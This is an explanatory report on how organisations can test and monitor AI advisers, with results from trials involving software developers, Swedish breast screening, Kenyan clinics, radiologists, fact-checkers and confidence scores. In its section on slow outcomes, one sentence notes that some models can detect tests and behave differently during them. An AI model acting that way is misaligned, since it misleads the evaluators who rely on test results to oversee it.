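In a crossover trial, each person works under both conditions, in a random order. Gallifant and colleagues used this design after their shadow run, with 17 research staff and 20 notes. The design suits small groups, but what people learn in the first half can affect their results in the second.

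Whichever method the council uses, it should count each case in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if staff ignored the advice. Excluding those cases would remove many in which the AI was obviously wrong, and make the system look better than it is.

### Outcomes chosen beforehand

The council should name one main outcome before the test begins, such as the share of answers with a serious error. Specialists should judge the answers without knowing which arm each came from. If the council instead compares 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference even if the advice has no effect. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one also raises the risk of a false alarm, from 5% to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks.

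Staff opinions of the benefit should not be the main outcome. In the crossover trial by Gallifant and colleagues, 15 of the 17 participants preferred working with the AI, and average confidence in their own labels was 3.8 out of 5 with it and 3.1 without. Their overall accuracy in grading side effects was 84.3% with it and 80.0% without, but the difference was not reliable. They worked much faster with the AI, and some other measures of accuracy improved, so their preference was reasonable. But they might have preferred the AI just as strongly if it had saved time and introduced errors. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, AI advice more than doubled people's confidence while making their answers much worse.

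Surveys are still useful for finding out why people ignored the advice or found it awkward to use.

### How many cases a test needs

For a comparison of two error rates, p₁ without the advice and p₂ with it, the standard approximation is:

cases per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 10% to 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 cases per arm.

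| True change in errors | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 5% | about 430 |
| From 10% to 8% | about 3,200 |
| From 10% to 9% | about 13,500 |
| From 10% to 8%, with AI help in a quarter of the unassisted cases | about 5,600 |
| From 10% to 8%, randomised by person (80 cases each, ρ = 0.02) | about 8,300 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. The contact centre could collect 6,400 cases in a little over three months, but if specialists spent five minutes on each answer, checking them would take more than 530 hours. The policy team gets perhaps a few dozen questions a month, too few to run this test alone. It could pool its cases with those of other councils or look only for a large effect.

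Small tests are easy to misread. With 300 cases per arm, the measured difference in this example has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points either way, so "no significant difference" would be compatible with both a useful improvement and real harm. Many researchers don't calculate beforehand how many cases they need. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found sample-size calculations in only 22% of 131 studies of AI for eye images.

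### Monitoring and model updates

After adoption, staff may stop checking the advice carefully, residents may start asking different questions, and the system's success can distort its record. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If the alerts lead doctors to prevent deterioration in 20 of those 40, the share of alerts that look correct falls from 40% to 20%, even though the model is as accurate as before. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that hospitals can mistake this drop for a decline in the model's performance.

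If it is safe, the council can keep a small random share of cases, perhaps 5%, free of AI advice to see what would have happened without the system. It should also have specialists check a random sample of the answers that staff sent unedited, because staff may have left a draft unchanged either because it was good or because they didn't read it properly. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports little evidence about how organisations do any of this in practice, or how they decide to retire a model.

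An update can make all earlier results out of date. At Michigan, the first Epic model raised alerts at a score of 6. For the second version, the score that caught 60% of cases was between 14 and 37, so a hospital that upgraded and kept its old alert threshold would have received many more false alarms. The four health systems kept the old model running silently after they switched, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. Running the new version silently before the switch would be safer, but Wong, Currey and colleagues say the hospitals couldn't feasibly test both versions silently at the same time because they depended on the alerts.

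The council can keep a set of past questions and rerun it for every update, adding recent questions that the new model can't have seen in training. It should also check errors by subject, because the overall score can rise while answers on one subject get worse. If the new version corrects 20 old errors in 500 questions and introduces 10 new ones, its score rises by two percentage points. But if all 10 new errors concern evictions, the council should stop using the system for eviction questions.

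After a major update, the council should do another shadow run and, if the advice now looks different to staff, another pilot or A/B test. Staff who have learned where the old version fails may look for errors in the wrong places. The council can only retest if it knows the model has changed, so its contract should require notice of updates and, ideally, let it stay on the old version while it tests the new one. In the review of AI for eye images, only 27% of studies reported which version of the product they had tested.

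### Rare disasters and slow outcomes

No realistic trial can rule out rare disasters. The council would need about 30,000 cases without a disaster, or 15 months of questions, to show that a system causes disasters in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. It would need about 470,000 cases per arm to show in an A/B test that advice cuts the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000.

A good average can distract people from rare, serious failures. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) discusses a study in 16 Kenyan clinics, where AI advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases. It argues that this figure obscured serious harm in the other 1%, which clinicians did not reliably catch. For such failures, firm limits on what the system may do are more useful than a larger trial. Utah, for example, blocks its system from dispensing controlled drugs. Organisations can also hire people to try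 to make the system fail, and investigate every near miss.

When the outcome that matters takes years to appear, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring a near-term outcome that correlates with it. But advice could improve the near-term outcome without improving the long-term one. For example, a careers adviser might get more people into jobs within three months by steering them towards jobs they will soon leave.

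Some advice, such as how to word a letter to a bereaved tenant, has no ground truth, so nobody can calculate an error rate. An A/B test can still measure complaints or whether people understood the letter, and judges can rate it blind. Some models can also detect tests and behave differently during them, so results from live work deserve more weight than results from obvious test questions.

### Turning results into a rule

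Once the council has error rates for each type of question, it can compare the three ways of working:

expected cost per question = cost of staff time + error rate × average cost of an error

Suppose staff time costs £6 per question without the AI and £4 with it, and an answer from the AI alone costs almost nothing. An error costs £5 on a question about a bin collection, £200 on one about a tax discount and £5,000 on one about an eviction. The table gives invented error rates and the resulting costs.

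| Type of question | Staff alone | AI alone | Staff with AI | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin collections | 4% (£6.20) | 1% (£0.05) | 1% (£4.05) | Automate |
| Tax discounts | 10% (£26) | 9% (£18) | 6% (£16) | Advise staff |
| Evictions | 5% (£256) | 12% (£600) | 7% (£354) | Leave to staff |

A single accuracy figure for the whole system would have hidden these differences. Staff do worse on evictions when they see the advice, presumably because they follow some of its mistakes, so the council should not show it to them for evictions, even as a second opinion.

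The council should also allow for uncertainty in the error rates. If the 9% error rate for tax discounts comes from 400 questions, it has a margin of about 2.8 points, or £5.60 per question. That is more than the £2 difference between automating and advising, so the test doesn't show which is cheaper. Until it has more data, the council should keep staff involved, because they can catch an error before it reaches a resident. The margin hardly matters for bin collections, where errors would cost only about 13p per question even if the true error rate were 2.5%.

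The AI system could also split questions of the same type, answering simple discount questions itself and passing the rest to staff, as Utah's system passes some renewals to doctors. The council would then have to test the sorting as well as the answers, by checking random samples of both the questions the system kept and those it passed on.

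## What have trials of AI advice in real work found?

Trials in real work have mostly measured the average effect of giving people AI, and several have found effects that contradicted what the participants believed. These trials provide less evidence about whether people rely on AI too much or too little, because researchers can time a task or count missed cancers without recording which advice was right and who followed it.

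### Software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known trials, run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In it, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed the tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025.

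The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The estimated slowdown has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, but they were wrong about whether AI would help. Their predictions for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI.

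The developers could ignore the AI whenever they expected it to be useless, but screen recordings showed them using it in about 84% of the tasks that allowed it. In that sense they relied on the tool too much. They were choosier about its output, accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI code. The finished work was of similar quality with and without AI, so bad suggestions seem to have slowed the developers down without making the software worse. We can't tell from the acceptance rate whether they also rejected good code.

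Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from these results. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, and they think AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a range of 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a range of 15% less to 9% more. Neither saving is statistically reliable, but METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because developers had begun to avoid working without AI.

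Some developers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on the three in ten tasks that developers hold back and 10% on the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, the true average saving is 25%, but the trial will measure 10%. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any single task had taken. METR therefore calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the change and is redesigning the study.

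Surveys are easier to run, but the first trial is a reason to distrust them. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how far developers' impressions had differed from the measurements. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were losing time with it. That recollection could still be accurate, because the trial studied a different group and measured time rather than value.

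### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 to this standard or to screening supported by a commercial AI system. The AI scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, where the trial's lead researcher works.

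AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that earlier results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, with no increase in false positives. The main question was how AI support would affect interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

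| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (range 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI-supported screening as no worse if the top of this range was below 1.20, which it was. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range also allows for no change or a modest increase. AusDoc's headline therefore overstates the result. AuntMinnie's headline makes a different mistake, because a cancer found by screening is by definition not an interval cancer.

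The rise in sensitivity is statistically reliable, but most of it comes from extra cancers found at screening rather than from fewer missed ones. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, or nearly 80 more. There were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, only about 11 fewer. Randomisation should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish these possibilities.

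The result is reassuring about how the radiologists relied on AI, but the evidence is indirect. If low risk scores had made them careless, interval cancers should have risen, and if they had dismissed most of the AI's marks, they probably wouldn't have found so many more cancers. But these totals cover the whole procedure, so they don't show how often a radiologist overlooked a tumour because the score was low or dismissed a correct mark.

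### Clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most patients. Its first AI adviser, in 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and rated 85 of the responses good or outstanding and none harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice.

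The second version, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes in the background. Green meant no concerns, yellow meant there was advice the clinician could open or ignore, and red opened a warning the clinician had to acknowledge but did not have to follow. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups across 39,849 visits. The tool ran silently for the clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

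Penda tracked the share of visits that were "left in red", meaning that the AI's last check of at least one part of the visit still produced a red warning. At first, this share was 35–40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so showing clinicians the warnings had made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the warnings and found them generally sound. It then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each clinician their own rate and how it compared with everyone else's. The share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

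Stubbornness was only one reason for the slow start. The tool had also become sluggish under heavy use, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, too late for the advice to help. Penda fixed the delays and asked clinicians to write notes during the visit. These changes overlapped with the coaching, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. In the first month, clinicians with AI made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than those without, but neither difference was reliable. In the following seven weeks, the reductions were 16% and 13%, and both were reliable. If the trial had stopped after a month, readers might have concluded that the AI was no use, even though the clinicians had barely started using it.

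If the share of warnings left in red falls, people are agreeing with the AI more, but their judgment has not necessarily improved. Korom and colleagues tested the warnings by comparing the AI's final colour with the physicians' ratings. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in each part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Ended red | Ended yellow | Ended green |
|---|---|---|---|
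| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

A clinician with calibrated trust would use these colours differently for each part. Red was a useful warning about treatment and diagnosis, but it did not indicate whether the right tests had been ordered. Green did not rule out errors, since the physicians found them in a third of the treatments that ended green. They also found no error in about a third of those that ended red. By the end of the study, some clinicians left no visits in red, and they may have been changing sound decisions just to clear the red. The physicians' ratings are rough, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

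OpenAI funded this study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded a later, separate randomised trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In that trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

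After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (range 0.55 to 1.08). The plausible effect runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, perhaps because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other group. Expert reviewers more often judged the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate, but most patients in primary care recover anyway, so better decisions would have little visible effect on outcomes within two weeks.

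The average can also hide very important cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician called Njeri who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart. Njeri credits the tool with prompting a referral, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case can't show how often the advice was right or how often clinicians followed it.

Unusually, Agweyu and colleagues measured both the quality of the AI's advice and whether clinicians followed it, by having an expert panel review 1,000 red warnings.

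| Panel's rating of the advice | Warnings | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Clinicians disregarded good advice in 206 of 918 warnings (22%) and followed bad advice, at least in part, in 25 of 42 (60%). Under-reliance was therefore the more common error, but mainly because far more warnings contained good advice than bad. Clinicians were more likely to err when the advice was bad.

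Clinicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they followed 78% of the good advice at least partly, a higher rate than for bad advice. The two rates give a d′ of about 0.5, close to the value for the mostly experimental decisions that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. But clinicians were no more likely to follow good advice in full (20%) than bad advice (21%). All these comparisons are uncertain because there were only 42 pieces of bad advice.

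The panel judged 72% of the clinicians' responses to be unjustified, but in most of those the clinicians had followed some of the AI's advice. The panel approved of 86 of the 573 responses that followed some of the advice and 18 of the 232 that followed none. A response could therefore be judged unjustified even if the clinician followed the most important suggestion and skipped the rest. The review also covered only cases in which the AI raised an alarm, so it can't show how often clinicians wrongly took the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing was wrong.

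### Radiologists and fact-checkers

Economists ran two experiments on how people combine AI predictions with their own judgment. In the first, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. With each X-ray, they saw the AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers judged their answers against the assessments of five highly experienced chest radiologists. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

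Showing radiologists the AI's estimates moved their own probabilities towards those estimates but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident and fell when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Showing them the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy.

The researchers traced the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent of their own even though both came from the same X-ray. The second mistake, which Amin and colleagues modelled as correlation neglect, can do harm because a radiologist who counts the same shadow twice becomes too sure of a diagnosis. Giving the AI too little weight can't do harm by itself, because someone who moves only part of the way towards good evidence still moves in the right direction.

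In the second experiment, from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked online participants in 2024 whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned money for correct answers. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers used tens of thousands of statements with known answers to turn its scores into calibrated probabilities, so that about 70% of statements given a 70% probability were true.

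The researchers first measured the accuracy of about 1,500 participants at each level of AI confidence. They used the results to design several ways of sharing the work, then tested these on a new group.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three probabilities standing for low, middle or high | 72.5% |
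| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without advice | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the AI's probability | 74.9% |

People did better with the AI's advice than without it, but still slightly worse than the AI alone. When the AI was confident, they would have done better by always agreeing with it. When it was unsure, they were more accurate than it was. For example, when the AI gave a probability of 50%, which is no better than a guess, people were right 62% of the time. The best results came from letting the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69% and leaving the other cases to people. Showing people the AI's probability in those cases barely helped, because a probability in that middle range carries little information.

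People also put in less effort when the AI sounded certain. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's answer was a confident "true" than when it was uncertain. Saving effort makes sense if one then accepts the answer, but they often looked less carefully and overruled the AI anyway. The lost effort reduced accuracy only modestly, and the way they weighed the evidence was a larger problem. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

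The fact-checkers and the radiologists resisted the AI for different reasons. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring explains that the fact-checkers overrated their own information, while the radiologists judged their own skill realistically but underrated the AI's. Fact-checkers might therefore benefit more from a record of their own mistakes, and radiologists from a record of the AI's results.

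For the radiologists too, the best policy usually gave a case either to the AI or to an unaided person. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on that study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued for this separation of roles in an editorial that RSNA (2025) summarises. Rajpurkar describes current practice as "stuck between distrust and dependence". The MASAI trial separated the roles less strictly. The AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but at least one always did.

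To divide work between people and AI, an organisation needs enough cases with known answers to check whether the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy, and has to repeat the check when the cases or the model change. The best division also changes as models improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send some statements to people, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, and would perform only slightly better than leaving everything to the AI. They calculated this from the behaviour of the earlier participants, without running a new experiment.

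### What happens to unaided judgment

Most of these studies measure how people perform while they have AI. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab also tested what happened when they took the AI away. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the study, which the team presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, sometimes with a chatbot's help and sometimes alone.

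Participants were 21% more accurate with the chatbot. By the fourth week, however, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. If the 21% is a relative gain rather than a gain in percentage points, someone who started at 60% would reach about 73% with the chatbot and fall to 45% without it. About a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes even as their results declined.

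The researchers described a fifth of participants as "dependency developers", who gradually stopped working things out and accepted what the chatbot told them. For these people, over-reliance seems to have grown with use, which researchers can't detect in a single laboratory session. Over-reliance also leads to more over-reliance, because people need some skill of their own to notice when a chatbot is wrong about the news.

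The study was small, used only about 50 news items and drew its participants from the United States and Britain. A fall over time could also come from boredom or from harder items in the later weeks. Comparing chatbot users with people who practise for the same four weeks without it would rule this out.

Such a decline isn't inevitable. At Penda, the share of visits in which the AI's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings, and stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. The clinicians who saw the warnings seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them, although some may only have learned to write notes that would pass the check.

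One difference is that AI Consult responded to decisions that clinicians had already written down, whereas a chatbot that gives its verdict straight away leaves people less to do. Similarly, participants in the MIT study tended to do better alone later if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, though this slowed them down at the time. Direct answers were more likely to make people dependent on the chatbot.

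### Average benefits and individual decisions

Complementarity means that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Most of the experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues did not find it, according to *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). That paper also proves that no fixed rule for combining two forecasters' probabilities is safe in every situation unless the rule essentially always follows the same forecaster. According to *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), the result of combining people and AI depends on the type of task and on which of the two is better at it.

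The experiments in the meta-analysis predate the models of 2025 and 2026, but the fact-checking results fit the same pattern. People with advice did better than people without it but worse than the AI alone. People and the AI together did better than either alone only when the researchers divided the cases between them. The developer, mammography and Kenyan trials had no group in which the AI worked alone, so they can't show whether people with advice did better or worse than the AI would have done by itself.

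These trials are most useful for correcting beliefs about average benefit. Even after weeks of using AI, the METR developers wrongly believed it had saved them time. All the Penda clinicians who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved their care, and three quarters called the effect substantial, but the later trial could not confirm any benefit to patients within two weeks. Trials can also correct pessimism. METR's finding of a 19% slowdown applies to tools from early 2025, not to AI in general, and METR believes that developers now work faster with AI.

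An individual user can't tell from an average benefit which advice to accept. Among the trials in real workplaces, only the one by Agweyu and colleagues reported people's responses to good and bad advice separately, after experts reviewed saved warnings. Other organisations could review their own records the same way, but they would need large samples because good advisers are rarely wrong. At the rate of bad advice in the Kenyan trial, reviewers would have to read about 4,800 warnings to find 200 that clinicians should have rejected.

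## How can a person judge a single piece of advice?

Trials and shadow runs measure how often an adviser is right, but a person who receives an answer still has to decide whether to accept it, reject it or check it. If they accept every answer unchecked, they accept all the errors too, but checking every answer can take longer than working without AI.

### When a check is worth its cost

For someone who would otherwise follow the advice, a check is worth making if:

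cost of the check < chance that the advice is wrong × loss from following wrong advice × chance that the check catches the error

Suppose a homeowner shows a chatbot a photo of a crack in a wall, and the chatbot says the crack is only in the plaster and can wait. The answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is, waiting will add $5,000 to the repair bill. The homeowner could mark each end of the crack in pencil and look again in a month, which would catch 60% of such errors. This check is worth up to 0.10 × $5,000 × 0.60, or $300. If it takes $20 worth of the homeowner's time, they should do it.

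A $20 check with this catch rate is worth buying unless the chance of an error is below about 0.7%. The homeowner therefore needs only a rough idea of the adviser's record, unless the check costs about as much as it is worth.

The share of errors a check catches is easier to overlook. Rereading the chatbot's answer to see if it sounds right takes almost no effort, but the lay readers who judged medical answers mostly missed faults that took outside knowledge to spot. If rereading catches only 2% of errors, it is worth $10. Asking a second chatbot is worth more, but it won't catch an error that both chatbots make.

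A check can also make someone reject correct advice. If harmless cracks appear to grow 5% of the time, and the homeowner then pays $1,000 for a needless repair, these false alarms cost 0.90 × 0.05 × $1,000, or $45 on average. That reduces the value of the check from $300 to $255.

Aids for judging advice can make a check cheaper or show which answers need one. Suppose a property manager has 100 such cracks, and a score divides the chatbot's answers into 50 with a 2% chance of error and 50 with an 18% chance. A check is worth $60 per answer in the first group and $540 per answer in the second. If each check costs $200, checking all 100 answers gains an average of $100 per crack, while checking only the riskier 50 gains an average of $170 across all 100 cracks.

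### Confidence scores

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, which could sort answers in this way if the scores are calibrated.

In a 2026 conference paper, *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how much people depend on an AI's stated confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time, with a note that it was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The note was helpful on eight puzzles, where it gave high confidence in a right answer or slight confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and gave moderate confidence on the other five.

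The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the note was helpful and by only two when it was misleading. People also made both kinds of error less often with helpful notes. The researchers scored each error on a scale where 1 means that people changed their answer as often as they kept it, and higher scores mean more of the error. The score for letting wrong advice overturn a right answer was 0.14 with helpful notes and 0.46 with misleading ones. The score for keeping a wrong answer despite right advice was 0.54 with helpful notes and 6.29 with misleading ones.

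The experiment shows that people follow unreliable confidence signals. Across the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the notes were helpful eight times and misleading seven times, barely better than chance. The experiment doesn't prove that confidence scores are better than no scores, because every piece of advice came with a note. The helpful and misleading notes also appeared on different puzzles. And the helpful notes were much more informative than real scores, since even a perfectly calibrated score of 80% accompanies a wrong answer one time in five.

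People also seem bad at noticing when an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photos with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem. People followed wrong advice more often when the AI was overconfident and rejected right advice more often when it was underconfident. The AI raised accuracy by 11.9 points when its confidence was calibrated, 7.2 when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low.

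In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three quarters now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and their overall results did not improve.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. Its 200 participants each watched coloured dots for a second, saw an AI's confidence score and its answer about which colour had the most dots, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help. After each of 50 rounds, participants learned whether they had judged correctly. One group saw a reversed scale, on which high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

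| Confidence scores | Correct in first ten rounds | Correct in last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With standard scores, participants accepted 90% of right answers, up from 72%, and 18% of wrong answers, down from 48%. This raised d′, a measure of how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones, from about 0.6 to 2.2.

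Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model:

believed log-odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the stated confidence

In the model, baseline trust and sensitivity both change after each round in proportion to how far the result differed from what the person expected. Someone using an overconfident AI can therefore learn to subtract something from every score. Reversed scores are harder because sensitivity has to become negative, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned to read them backwards. Their sensitivity ended up near zero, which means they mostly ignored the scores.

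Feedback alone can't explain why these participants did so much better than those who identified cities, because the second group of city participants got feedback too. One difference is that the pattern was easier to see in the dots experiment, where the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% correctly. When the scores were too high, an answer with 60% confidence was almost certainly wrong, and one with 90% was almost certainly right. In the city experiment, the AI's average confidence was only ten points too high or too low. It takes about 140 answers with known results to reliably distinguish an adviser that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70%.

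The city participants also had their own opinions to weigh against the advice. Telling people that an AI is overconfident doesn't show them how much to subtract from its scores, and many seem to have responded by trusting it less in general. A more useful display would show how often past answers with the same score were right. A chatbot's remark that it is "90% sure" means little until someone has checked how often it is right when it says so.

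### Explanations

An explanation can make advice easier to check by showing a person where to look. If the chatbot's explanation is that the crack follows the joint between two sheets of plasterboard, the homeowner can tap along the wall to find the joint. A general assurance that such cracks are common and rarely serious gives the homeowner nothing new to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used this idea to interpret experiments in which explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* Some tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, were so easy that people could do them just as quickly without an explanation. Other tasks were hard, but their explanations were often just as hard to follow. Explanations should therefore help most when checking them takes much less work than doing the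 task.

A reader can often check a spelling or grammar correction quickly against the relevant rule. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected short texts with suggestions that came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced it more.

Medical diagnosis is harder to check. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses with AI advice that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right but lowered it when the advice was wrong. In another draft, Khanna and colleagues report a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. They conclude that explanations made advice more persuasive whether or not it was right, so students ignored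 correct advice less often but followed wrong advice more often.

With the second pair of figures, explanations would still raise average accuracy by about 1.9 points, because the AI was usually right. But they would lower accuracy on any group of cases where the AI was right less than about 52% of the time. An average gain can therefore hide a loss on the doubtful cases, where a person most needs to judge well.

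Written reasons can also be persuasive when there is no right answer to check them against. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. 72 experts and 156 other screeners decided which of 48 entries to a 2024 health competition should advance. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

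For objective criteria, giving screeners a rationale made no significant difference to how often they followed the AI. For subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and both experts and non-experts showed this effect. When the AI recommended rejecting an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked through its advice more often were likelier to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale. They may have found mistakes in the reasoning, or they may have looked more closely because they already disagreed.

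A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that people screened entries better with AI help than alone, whether or not the AI gave a rationale. The rationale did not improve quality further, and it may have led screeners to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, people given a rationale were less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong. The rationale therefore increased over-reliance, and any reduction in under-reliance was too small to improve the decisions.

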